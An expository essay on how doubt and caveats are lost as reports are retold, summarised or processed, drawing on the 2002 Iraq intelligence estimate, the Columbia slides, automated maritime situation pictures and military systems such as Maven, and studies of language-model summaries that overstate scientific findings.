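Speakers seem to have left out reliability because it did not come to mind while they were talking. Even when their bonus depended equally on reliability and direction, about 70 per cent of the information about reliability was lost, compared with 30 per cent for direction. A reminder on the recording screen to mention both closed the gap completely. When Graeber and colleagues asked the speakers afterwards how reliable the original had been, they remembered it well. They also considered reliability as important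 to pass on as direction, and most thought it would be easier. Shortening explains little of the loss. The longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, yet fewer than 30 per cent of them mentioned reliability, because speakers used the extra words for the forecaster's arguments.

Everyday habits may contribute to the loss of doubt. In a large collection of English conversations, people asking for information almost never asked how reliable it was.

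This is encouraging, because a prompt is easy to add. The town could add "How sure are you, and what could you not check?" to its inspection form. But the experiment covered only one retelling between strangers online, and none of the speakers had a boss hoping for a particular answer.

### Shading a report for a superior

Research on what subordinates tell superiors goes back to the 1970s, and much of it is thin. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, summarise early studies by Athanassiades (1973) and by Roberts and O'Reilly (1974). These studies linked distortion to personality, including trust in others and ambition, and to the degree of authority in the organisation, and suggested that people were especially reluctant to pass bad news upwards. In a later survey, 40 employees gave hierarchy as a reason for keeping quiet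 in 20 per cent of the cases they mentioned. Reitzig and Maciejovsky point out that such surveys can't separate the effect of hierarchy from the effects of whatever else accompanies it.

Their own study used records of actual decisions. A European consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees invited staff to submit ideas for improving its products and processes. A middle manager read each idea, usually about 50 words long, and could pass it up for consideration across the business, pursue it locally with colleagues of the same rank, or drop it. The analysis covered 9,765 ideas and 110 middle managers.

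Reitzig and Maciejovsky found that managers with more superiors passed fewer ideas upward. They estimated that adding one manager at the second-highest level of a division meant roughly 10 per cent fewer ideas came up from below. Hierarchy had no such effect on the ideas that managers pursued locally with their peers. Sah and Stiglitz had expected later checks to make reviewers more lenient, which would lead managers with more superiors to pass more ideas upward.

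However, the researchers measured hierarchy by division, and the company had only three main divisions. They controlled for division size and for many features of the ideas and managers, but some other difference between the divisions could still explain part of the result.

To find out why managers might hold ideas back, the researchers ran an experiment in which 60 students screened ideas for one or two simulated superiors. Some students paid a fine if they forwarded a bad idea, which represented the fear of criticism. Others paid a fee for every idea they forwarded, good or bad, which represented the trouble of answering questions about it. Adding a second superior reduced the number of ideas forwarded by about two in every ten with the fee, but by only about a tenth of one idea with the fine. The researchers had set the payments so that students would gain by holding ideas back in both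 conditions, so the experiment shows how people respond to such deterrents, not how strong the deterrents are in real offices.

None of this measures what happens to doubt. Dropping a caveat differs from dropping a weak idea, because the weak claim still goes up and now looks strong. But caveats also invite questions, and if managers hold back ideas to avoid the bother of answering questions, they could well hold back caveats for the same reason. In that case, even a superior who punishes nobody may receive reports with the doubts removed.

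### Readers who take an estimate as a fact

Readers can ignore doubts even when a writer states all of them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern of this kind in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who produced figures for a missile's accuracy knew about the assumptions and awkward test results behind the figures, and had doubts about them. People committed to the missile programme who used the figures but had not produced them doubted them least. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons doubted them a great deal. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore starts high, dips and rises again. MacKenzie called the dip the "certainty trough".

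An engineer doubts a figure because she knows how her team arrived at it, while an opponent doubts it because he distrusts the team. A decision-maker who hears doubts only from opponents may wrongly conclude that all doubt about the figure is political.

MacKenzie sketched the curve from interviews and documents, without measuring anyone's certainty. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen examined it in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), using fieldwork among climate modellers. She found that some modellers were too attached to their models to see the weaknesses clearly, and that scientists who worked with observations were sometimes better placed to judge the models. People close to the work may therefore know its faults and still be reluctant to admit them, even to themselves. The trough remains a plausible generalisation from case studies of this sort.

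It also has two possible causes, which such studies can't easily separate. Users may ignore doubts because they want the programme to succeed, or they may never have heard about them. The experiment by Graeber and colleagues shows that doubts can fail to reach people even when nobody involved has a stake in the matter.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while the United States was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry, later wrote in its *Case Study* that the estimate's main conclusions were "all wrong". After the invasion, investigators had found no substantial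 chemical stockpiles, no stocks of biological agents and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute, found that assessments of Iraq's weapons were generally accurate and cautious before 2002, especially on nuclear weapons, but shifted dramatically in October 2002. The intelligence agencies had gained little new evidence by then. They had relied heavily on United Nations inspectors, who left Iraq in 1998, and most of what they knew dated from before the 1991 Gulf War.

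The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the estimate was written. Work had begun by 12 September, and the officials in charge printed the final version on 1 October. Estimates normally took three to six months. To save time, the officials borrowed wording from existing papers. They circulated a draft on 23 September and spent one day going through it with analysts from the agencies. They also skipped the usual review by outside experts, and one of them told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

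Some of the doubt had disappeared before anyone wrote a summary, because analysts had built assessments on earlier assessments, a practice the committee called "layering". They had taken the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Largely on that basis, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement was the main basis for their conclusion that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Readers of the estimate could not tell that the tonnage depended so heavily on the truck's presence.

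Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three steps was 70 per cent likely to be right if the one before it was. The probability that all three were right would be 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. An analyst who took each earlier conclusion as given would have put the last one at 70 per cent. Iraq could still have had the weapons even if the inference from the truck was wrong, but the case for them would then have needed other evidence.

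The estimate's opening summary, the "key judgments", omitted some of the doubt that remained in the body. A State Department analyst told the committee that there had been too little time to make the summary reflect "what was in the back of the book", and that many readers read only the summary. A CIA analyst said the flat statement that Baghdad "has" chemical and biological weapons should have begun with "we assess".

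Three days after the classified estimate, the government published an unclassified paper with almost the same key judgments. The differences in wording are small but important.

| Subject | Classified estimate, 1 October | Public paper, 4 October |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons programme | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active |
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | Production has begun, "probably including" the same four agents |
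| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information", probably 100 to 500 metric tons | "Probably" "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Small unmanned aircraft | "Probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents"; Air Force intelligence disagrees in a footnote | "Most analysts" hold this view; no footnote |
| Aluminium tubes | Probably not for nuclear use, according to the Department of Energy | Probably for conventional weapons, "some believe" |

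The official responsible for the public paper gave the committee a mundane explanation for the missing "we judge". In May, months before anyone asked for the estimate, he had told the drafter of an early version to avoid "we", because nobody yet knew which body would be named as author and readers would wonder who "we" were. When staff later added the estimate's key judgments to that paper, they removed "we judge" and "we assess". He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear enough that these were judgements. But the paper could have avoided "we" and still expressed doubt. A 1998 public paper on the same subject used "we" only once, yet kept phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests".

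Officials left out the names of the dissenting agencies for a different reason. They feared that if Iraq learned American experts believed the tubes were for rockets, it would use this as a cover story. The public therefore could not see that the dissenters included the Department of Energy, which had the government's nuclear experts, and Air Force intelligence, which was mainly responsible for analysing unmanned aircraft. This resembles the near side of MacKenzie's trough, in that the people who knew the technology best doubted the most. The fit is only partial because many analysts who worked closely on Iraq were convinced. Several told the committee that more time would have improved the wording but not changed their main conclusions.

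If the caveats had survived, the estimate would have been more honest but just as wrong, and the caveats would have told readers little. "We judge" marks a statement as a judgement but gives no probability, so a senator who needed to be 90 per cent sure before supporting a war could not have told whether the evidence was strong enough. The authors also sometimes admitted to gaps in ways that increased the alarm. They wrote that they were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest, but did not add that there might be little to hide.

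Doubts also failed to reach the people at the top. Nearly all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. According to the WMD Commission, people in the intelligence agencies knew of serious doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. Nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech. The commission also criticised the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing because they were too short to explain doubts fully and their headlines omitted them. Successive articles could seem to confirm one another even when they all relied on the same source.

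Some readers then claimed more than the text did. Senator Jay Rockefeller, who had helped to lead the Senate inquiry, said in the Congressional Record that the committee had later found that the administration "repeatedly presented intelligence as fact". The public could not check at the time, because the White House published extracts from the classified estimate only in July 2003, four months after the invasion (National Security Archive, 2004).

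It is harder to establish whether analysts slanted their conclusions to please their superiors. The Senate committee and the presidential commission both found no evidence of political pressure, and the analysts told the commission that pressure had never changed their judgements. But people can lean towards what a superior hopes to hear without being asked, and may not notice they are doing it. In additional views attached to the Senate report, Rockefeller and two other Democrats argued that the report had not fully explained the pressure created by officials who had already announced their conclusions in public.

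### Columbia

Foam from the fuel tank struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia shortly after its launch in January 2003. A team of engineers estimated the damage while the shuttle was in orbit and presented their results on slides. The board that investigated the accident reprinted one slide in its report that August, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of information.

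The slide's title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", suggested that earlier tests had erred on the safe side. The most important fact, in small type near the bottom, was that the foam that hit the wing was estimated at 1,920 cubic inches, while the pieces in the tests the engineers were relying on had measured about 3, making them about 640 times smaller.

The slide stated the doubt, but its title gave the opposite impression. The board thought it easy to see how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. More of the uncertainty was then lost when a manager who had heard the engineers summarised their findings aloud for the team in charge of the mission. Engineers had also asked for images of the wing, which might have reduced the uncertainty, but managers did not obtain them. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth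 on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Official inquiries show how doubt is lost better than they show how often the loss does harm, because governments hold them after disasters. Nobody investigates the many summaries whose omitted doubts turned out not to matter. One such inquiry, the presidential commission on Iraq, described hindsight as "an occupational hazard".

### Standard words for probability

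Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote America's national estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, saw how badly words could convey probability. In 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant that the odds of an attack were about 65 to 35, but a reader at the State Department thought the phrase meant a much lower chance. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what likelihood they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he proposed fixing the meaning of a few terms, with "probable", for instance, meaning roughly 75 per cent. The Senate Intelligence Committee quoted his demand that readers be able to tell "what is certain knowledge and what is reasoned judgment".

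American intelligence agencies eventually adopted a scale of this kind. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts and was first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, has a seven-step scale, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99). "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20.

Readers do not pick up these meanings on their own. Wintle and colleagues tested the scale with 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official range 32 per cent of the time. Putting the definitions in a separate window, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, helped little. When the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the match rose to 66 per cent, but about a third of interpretations still fell outside the stated range.

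Even a reader who knows exactly what range a term covers needs the number to decide what to do when the threshold for acting lies inside that range. Flood forecasts of 15 per cent and 7 per cent would both be "very unlikely", but only the first would call for evacuation in the riverside town with its 10 per cent threshold.

The directive also tells analysts to state their confidence and the probability in separate sentences. Confidence here means how good the basis for a judgement is. A forecaster might base a 15 per cent chance of flooding on fifty years of records, or on a single unreliable gauge and little else. Someone who must decide tonight should treat the two forecasts alike if both are well calibrated. If the decision can wait, waiting for a new reading is more worthwhile with the second forecast, because the reading is likely to change it more.

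Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), found that national security professionals could use such information. In survey experiments, their views of a proposed action changed with the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how far new information might alter the estimate. Readers cannot tell from a single label such as "moderate confidence" which of these the analyst has in mind. The 2002 estimate used that label for its conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

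Doubt expressed in standard terms or numbers can still be lost when a report is passed on. In a further experiment, Graeber and colleagues gave the original forecasts as percentages, along with the forecaster's confidence in each, also as a percentage. As before, the people who retold the forecasts lost much more of the information about reliability than of the forecast itself.

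## How an automated situation picture is made

In many organisations, software now processes reports before any person reads them. For example, a coastguard officer may watch ships on a digital map that software builds from radar, camera and radio reports. The map is a situation picture, a compiled account of what is happening for people who must act on it. When several reports seem to concern the same ship, the software combines them into one estimate, a process engineers call data fusion. Any doubt about the reports reaches the officer only if the designers chose to pass it on at every step, whereas people retelling a forecast leave out doubts because they forget to mention them.

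The main reason for automating this work is the volume of data. Fischer (2016), in *Wissensbasierte probabilistische Modellierung für die Situationsanalyse am Beispiel der maritimen Überwachung*, a German dissertation on maritime surveillance, puts the world's merchant fleet in 2012 at about 87,000 ships, excluding the smallest. She argues that more sensors mean more data, and that software should relieve decision-makers by processing the data and showing them the results. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a study published by the US Army War College, writes that people used to assemble the picture themselves and now interpret one that machines have largely assembled.

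### One ship, seven steps

A vessel without lights is moving slowly above an undersea cable at night. The table follows it through an invented coastguard system.

| Step | What goes in | Threshold or rule | What drops out | Who set the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes | Strong echo on three sweeps out of five | Weak and irregular echoes | Radar engineers; the operator can adjust it for rough seas |
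| Classification | Night-camera image | Label with the highest score, if above 50% | The other labels and all the scores | The people who chose the labels and sorted the training images |
| Matching | Radar track, radio identity reports | Less than 500 metres apart | The possibility of two ships | Software engineers |
| Fusion | Matched reports | Precise reports count for more | Disagreement between the reports | Engineers, using the sensor makers' error figures |
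| Estimate of intent | Track, type, chart of cables | "Suspicious" above 60% | Innocent explanations | Analysts who described suspicious behaviour |
| Ranking | Scores of all ships in the area | First ten | The eleventh ship and all below it | The watch commander |
| Display | The ten ships | One symbol each | Probabilities and sources | The authors of the symbol standard |

The detection rule exists because waves also reflect radar. At one spot on the water, a wave might give a strong echo on 1 per cent of sweeps and a small wooden boat on 60 per cent. If the sweeps are independent, requiring three strong echoes in five cuts false alarms at that spot to about 1 in 100,000. The same rule almost never misses a steel trawler that gives a strong echo on 95 per cent of sweeps, but it finds the wooden boat only 68 per cent of the time, and no later step can recover a boat that the rule discarded.

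Empty water on the screen can therefore mean that there was no echo, that the system discarded the echo, or that no sensor covers the area. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung policy paper *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* warns of such gaps in coverage in Germany, where it sees dangerous blind spots in low airspace, especially for small drones.

A classifier gives each possible label a score, perhaps 55 per cent for "trawler", 30 for "tug" and 15 for "patrol vessel". If the system passes on only the label "trawler", the next step treats a ship that scored 55 the same as one that scored 99. A vessel whose type is not on the list may still get the label of the type it most resembles.

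Matching is difficult because reports arrive at different times. Larger ships broadcast their name, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System. At 12 knots a ship covers about 370 metres a minute, so a two-minute-old report places it about 740 metres behind its current position. With a 500-metre matching limit, the system would draw the ship twice unless it first projected the old position forward. A 2-kilometre limit would avoid this, but if a vessel that was not broadcasting stayed close to a trawler that was, the system could give it the trawler's name.

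Fusion can reduce uncertainty as well as absorb it. Suppose the radar puts the ship 12.0 kilometres from the coast with a typical error of 200 metres, and a camera puts it at 12.5 kilometres with a typical error of 400 metres. The standard method weights each report by one over its squared error, here 4 to 1. The result is 12.1 kilometres with a typical error of about 180 metres, smaller than that of either report alone.

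As with the two hikers' sightings, combining two reports does not reduce the error if one only repeats the other. If two copies of one radar reading arrive through different networks, the formula gives an error of 141 metres, although the actual error is still 200. If the matching step wrongly pairs reports of two different ships, the formula gives a position between them, where there may be no ship.

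Before a system can estimate intent, its designer has to define what suspicious behaviour looks like. Fischer's system builds complex situations out of simple ones and links them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of connected probabilities that the software updates as observations arrive. Because filling in the network's probability tables by hand is very difficult, she lets the user supply a few values that are more intuitive, such as how many supporting observations in a row should raise the probability from its starting value to its maximum. A user who chooses five instead of ten gets earlier alarms but also more false alarms.

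Fischer based her situations on a catalogue of anomalies from the German armed forces' technical centre for ships and naval weapons, so the people who compiled it helped decide what would count as suspicious. She tested the system on simulated and real data. Even so, a probability built from the user's expectations may not be calibrated, and only a record of outcomes can show whether it is.

Pfaff points out that this step is also harder to check than classification. If a classifier labels something a tank, an operator can check the label against the sensor data. An estimate of what an enemy intends usually rests on incomplete information, and operators often have nothing to compare it with.

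A ranked list has a threshold that changes with the amount of traffic. A ship might rank fourth on a quiet night but, on the same evidence, fifteenth during a regatta. A list of ten would then leave it out, although missing it would do as much harm as on the quiet night.

The officer sees one symbol at the end of the chain. Military symbol sets can indicate some doubt, with identities such as "suspect" and "assumed friend", but they do not show how much doubt there is or which step it came from.

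Four of the steps make claims that can be true or false. Suppose the system is right 95 per cent of the time that there is a vessel at all. When that is right, it is right about the type 90 per cent of the time. When both are right, it attaches the correct identity report 90 per cent of the time, and when all three are right, it judges intent correctly 80 per cent of the time. The probability that every step is right is

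0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.62.

The screen shows one firm symbol. An officer who knew only the accuracy of the last step would put her confidence at 80 per cent. If her threshold for ordering a boarding were 70 per cent, she would order it, even though the correct figure is below that threshold.

The 62 per cent is not exactly the probability that the ship is a threat, because the system can misjudge the type and still be right about the intent. Each figure is conditional on the earlier steps being right, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But somebody has to measure the figures that way. Testing each component separately on clean inputs doesn't show how it behaves after an earlier component has made a mistake.

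### What a filter leaves out

Automated systems also filter messages, much as they rank ships. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, has been testing a crisis-warning program called "Prometheus KI" since 2021. According to Högl and Jüngst's essay on AI and the Bundeswehr's principles of leadership, *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten*, the program sorts incoming messages, checks how relevant and urgent they are, and prepares them for a situation picture. It reduces more than 10,000 messages a day to about 50, doing in seconds what used to take soldiers several hours.

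Högl, a former parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, and Jüngst give no error rates. How much a filter of this kind might miss depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of messages that matter before any filtering. The following figures are invented and do not describe Prometheus. Of 10,000 messages, 50 matter. The filter passes 95 per cent of those and wrongly passes 1 per cent of the rest:

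0.95 × 50 + 0.01 × 9,950 = 47.5 + 99.5 = 147.

Only about a third of the messages that get through are relevant, even though the filter makes few mistakes of either kind. In the terms used for the missing walker, passing the filter is strong evidence of relevance, with a likelihood ratio of 95, but the starting odds were only 1 to 199. The filter also blocks two or three relevant messages, so nobody sees them.

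Staff will notice irrelevant messages that the filter lets through, because they have to read them, but they won't notice relevant ones that it rejects. If two or three of each day's roughly 9,850 rejected messages are relevant, an officer who checks 100 of them at random every day would find a relevant one about every 39 days. She could learn more by reading the messages that scored just below the threshold, if the filter keeps the scores, or by sending in test messages that she knows should get through.

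On a bad day the filter can seem more accurate to staff while missing more important messages. If 500 of the 10,000 messages matter and the error rates stay the same, 570 get through and 83 per cent of them are relevant. Staff see a much smaller share of false alarms than usual, but the filter loses 25 important messages instead of two or three. The error rates might also get worse, since a crisis can produce messages unlike any that the designers tested. A filter with a fixed limit of 50 messages would lose at least 450 of the important ones.

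A person reading 10,000 messages in place of the filter, at ten seconds each, would need nearly 28 hours and would probably miss more than 5 per cent of the important ones. But people tend to miss different things, so a second reader would catch some of what the first missed, while a second copy of the same filter would reject the same messages again.

Högl and Jüngst want soldiers who work with Prometheus to know which sources it evaluates and by what basic criteria. They argue that soldiers who cannot follow even in outline how it produced a picture cannot base decisions on that picture with a clear conscience. They also suggest programming such software to leave out false reports, because these could distort the picture. This would add another threshold, since the software would have to classify reports as true or false and might well drop a true but surprising one.

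### Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System combines most of these steps in one product. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage. In 2023 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the part that analyses imagery. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, this software detects, identifies and characterises objects in images and video, and feeds the results to other platforms. Palantir supplies Maven Smart System itself, which shows data from many sources on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends weapons.

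DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, gave that March. He said decision-makers had been consulting "eight or nine systems" every day, and that Maven fused these into one display. He then clicked three times on the map and said, "Magically, it becomes a detection." The detection moved into a workflow, where the system helped staff compare courses of action and choose what to strike the target with. In Luhmann's terms, the clicks had created a decision premise, because the people who choose the weapon start from the detection.

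A single display saves time and prevents officers from working with different versions of events. But when the systems were separate, officers could find errors by comparing them. March and Simon observed that a reader without the evidence can still ask whether one message fits with others. If software has already merged the reports, the reader may never learn that two of them disagreed. Maven's users can switch types of data on and off, so those who have time can still make some of these comparisons.

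Maven has spread quickly. The military was using it in every regional command by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*), and by September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard included it in its updated Force Design plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for the system in its 2027 budget.

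User counts and dollar figures do not show how well the Maven Smart System works. Several people told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

Officials have published more about speed than about accuracy. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025), speaking as director of the NGA, reported among other results that a team of 20 using Maven had matched or exceeded the efficiency of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the Iraq War. In one exercise, he said, the time from sensing a target to engaging it fell from hours to minutes. He said the most vital part of targeting was distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, but that the best measure of a year was "how quickly you're running inference", meaning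 how fast the models produce results. The NGA had also accredited two AI models by then, but he gave no error rates for them. In its own description, the agency sets the standard of matching or exceeding human performance, also without figures.

Whitworth also mentioned an Army goal for units to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or one every 72 seconds per person if 20 people shared them equally and did nothing else. Each person would have time to look at an image again, but hardly enough to trace the reports behind a symbol.

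Germany is at an earlier stage. The Bundeswehr is assessing about 30 AI tools for the battlefield and expects to start introducing them in 2027, according to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, a news item that cites Reuters.

### Keeping the doubt in the picture

Software can do all this without discarding the uncertainty. For each ship, a system can store a range of positions, a probability for each type it might be, and a list of the reports behind the estimate with their times and sources. Fischer's network uses probabilities throughout, so one noisy observation shifts the estimate without determining it.

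Carrying the doubt forward can change what an officer does. Another vessel near the cable is 90 per cent likely to be a local trawler that broadcasts its name. If it is the trawler, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will damage the cable. If it is some other ship, the chance is 80 per cent. A system that settles the identity first will show a risk of 5 per cent. One that keeps both possibilities open will show

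0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125,

or 12.5 per cent. An officer whose threshold for sending a patrol boat is 10 per cent would send it in the second case and not in the first.

Displays often leave out error ranges, alternative labels and lists of sources, because showing them for two hundred ships would make the map unreadable. Probabilities can also be lost when one program passes a result to another. If the receiving format has no field for a score, a detection scored at 0.62 arrives as a plain detection. Some sources are secret, so an officer may have permission to see the symbol but not the report behind it. Designers may also hesitate to show a number that nobody has checked for calibration, since "62 per cent" looks more exact than "suspect".

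Screen space is the easiest of these problems to solve. The map can show only the symbol until the officer selects it, then open the details, starting with the weakest step and any conflicting report. Pfaff recommends designs that make uncertainty visible, and this one would do so without filling the screen. Secrecy is harder, but the display could at least show that a hidden source exists and whether two symbols depend on the same one.

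Whitworth said in June 2025 that the NGA puts a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around its AI-made intelligence products, Breaking Defense reported. He added that no human took part in sending them out. Readers learn from the label where a product came from, but not how likely it is to be right.

BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German defence ministry's framework for AI, came into force in April 2026. It requires automatic logs of a system's inputs, its outputs and any changes people make, kept in storage that nobody can alter. Users must be able to understand results and, where necessary, check them in detail. The framework limits all of this to people who need to know, and it does not show that any existing system meets its requirements. A log is also more useful to an investigator than to an officer on watch, unless the display links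 to it.

### One picture, several readings

Emergency services call a shared situation picture a common operational picture. Under the American guidelines for managing incidents, it should give people on and off the scene "the same information about the incident". Wolbers and Boersma (2013), in *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, call this the "information warehouse" view, in which staff store facts in one place and others collect what they need. They object that people from different professions interpret the same fact differently. They prefer the image of a "trading zone", where people negotiate what the information means for each of them.

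The researchers observed ten exercises in Dutch field command centres, where officers from the police, fire brigade, medical services and local government met to manage simulated emergencies. They interviewed eight of the officers afterwards.

In one exercise, a man had turned on the gas in his flat and tried to cause an explosion. The fire officer wanted to clear everything within 500 metres because he remembered an explosion in Amsterdam that had thrown debris a long way. The area contained a school, a building site and a railway, and the police did not have enough people to close it. The Amsterdam site had also been more open, while here other buildings would stop much of the debris. In a similar exercise the next day, a police officer with expertise in explosives judged that 100 metres was enough, which reduces the area to one twenty-fifth. A map could have shown every officer the same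 500-metre circle without showing that it was based on the fire officer's memory of a different place, or that the police could not enforce it.

In another exercise, a ship leaked toxic gas condensate near a fishing boat full of injured passengers. The officers agreed to protect the boat with a screen of water, but the fire officer and the medical officer drew opposite conclusions about how urgent the rescue was. The fire officer thought the screen gave them enough time. The medical officer thought they had to get everyone off at once, before the screen failed, and she expected at least 60 casualties to arrive in the harbour together.

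Wolbers and Boersma studied only a small number of exercises, in which nobody's life was at stake, and described three in detail because those showed the negotiations most clearly. They did not compare teams that had a shared picture with teams that had none, so the study cannot show that such pictures fail to help. It does show that people can have the same information and still not understand what it means for one another's work. Wolbers and Boersma found similar disputes in official reports on real emergencies, including one between police and fire officers over closing a smoke-covered motorway in 2010.

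They propose giving officers time in meetings to explain what a piece of information means for their own work. This conflicts with the wish for speed, and they noticed that training often focused on deciding faster. In a later chapter, Wolbers and colleagues still describe producing a shared picture as a primary concern of crisis managers.

Automation makes the problem harder, because designers have to decide what is relevant before an emergency begins, and what is relevant depends on who is making the decision. *Situational awareness and command and control*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes the institute's work on extracting "decision-relevant information" from many sources and condensing it into situation pictures.

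In a third Dutch exercise, a gunman was holding a school class hostage. The medical officer asked how old the pupils were, because hospitals can take several 17-year-olds far more easily than several 11-year-olds, who need children's doctors and different doses. The police officer did not know. The field commander answered that they were high school students and moved on to how many were in the building, which was 27. The medical officer did not pursue the question.

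## Summaries and briefings written by language models

A written briefing has more room to express doubt than a symbol on a map. Managers increasingly get such briefings from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that condenses a folder of reports into one page leaves some reports out, drops qualifications from the ones it uses, picks one answer where they disagree, and writes everything in the same even tone. Each of these steps can remove uncertainty from the briefing.

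Choosing which reports to include involves a threshold, and as with filtered messages, the reader does not see those that fall below it. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* compared several modes of OpenAI's GPT-5 with human reviewers on the stages of a systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the research on a question. One mode tended to exclude too many articles, while another often favoured finding every relevant article over excluding irrelevant ones.

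### One paragraph, two summaries

Suppose a town is thinking of buying sensors that detect corrosion in footbridges. An engineer's report, invented for this example, reads:

> In a trial on 12 steel footbridges between May and September, the sensors flagged 9 of the 11 corroded joints that inspectors later confirmed. They also flagged 14 sound joints. Performance in winter may be worse. A second trial, with an older type of sensor, found no benefit. The sensors probably help inspectors decide where to look first, but we would not use them to declare a bridge safe.

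A first summary might read: "A summer trial on 12 footbridges found that sensors detected 9 of 11 corroded joints, with some false alarms. A second trial found no benefit. The results suggest that sensors can help inspectors set priorities." A summary of that summary might read: "Sensors detect most corrosion in footbridges and help inspectors set priorities."

| In the report | After one summary | After two |
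|---|---|---|
| 9 of 11 corroded joints flagged | Kept | "Most corrosion" |
| 14 sound joints flagged | "Some false alarms" | Gone |
| Winter performance may be worse | Only the word "summer" | Gone |
| Second trial found no benefit | Kept, without the older sensors | Gone |
| "Probably help" | "Suggest", "can help" | "Help" |
| Not for declaring a bridge safe | Gone | Gone |

A councillor could work out from the report that only 9 of the 23 flagged joints (39 per cent) were corroded, and that the sensors missed 2 of the 11 corroded joints. She could not work out either figure from the last sentence, which also turns a finding about 12 bridges in one summer into a claim about footbridges in general. A council that read only that sentence might well replace its inspections with sensors, the one use the engineer advised against.

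### How often models do this

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three changes: from the people in a study to a whole category of people, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. The second footbridge summary contains the first two of these changes.

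Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 31 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 46 with DeepSeek, 65 with ChatGPT-4o and 89 with Meta's Llama 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 broad conclusions.

The researchers also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Writers in a university press office, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts did.

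The standard is strict, since even changing "surgery was associated with less cancer" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralising. The researchers did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claim. Other changes were more serious. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In Llama's summary, this became "an effective and safe treatment option", although the abstract's conclusion included nothing about safety.

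Newer models have since replaced all ten. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones for a related fault, changing how certain a statement sounds. Five models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then compared each rewrite with its original. On a sample of 240 pairs, the comparing model's judgements were closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's were.

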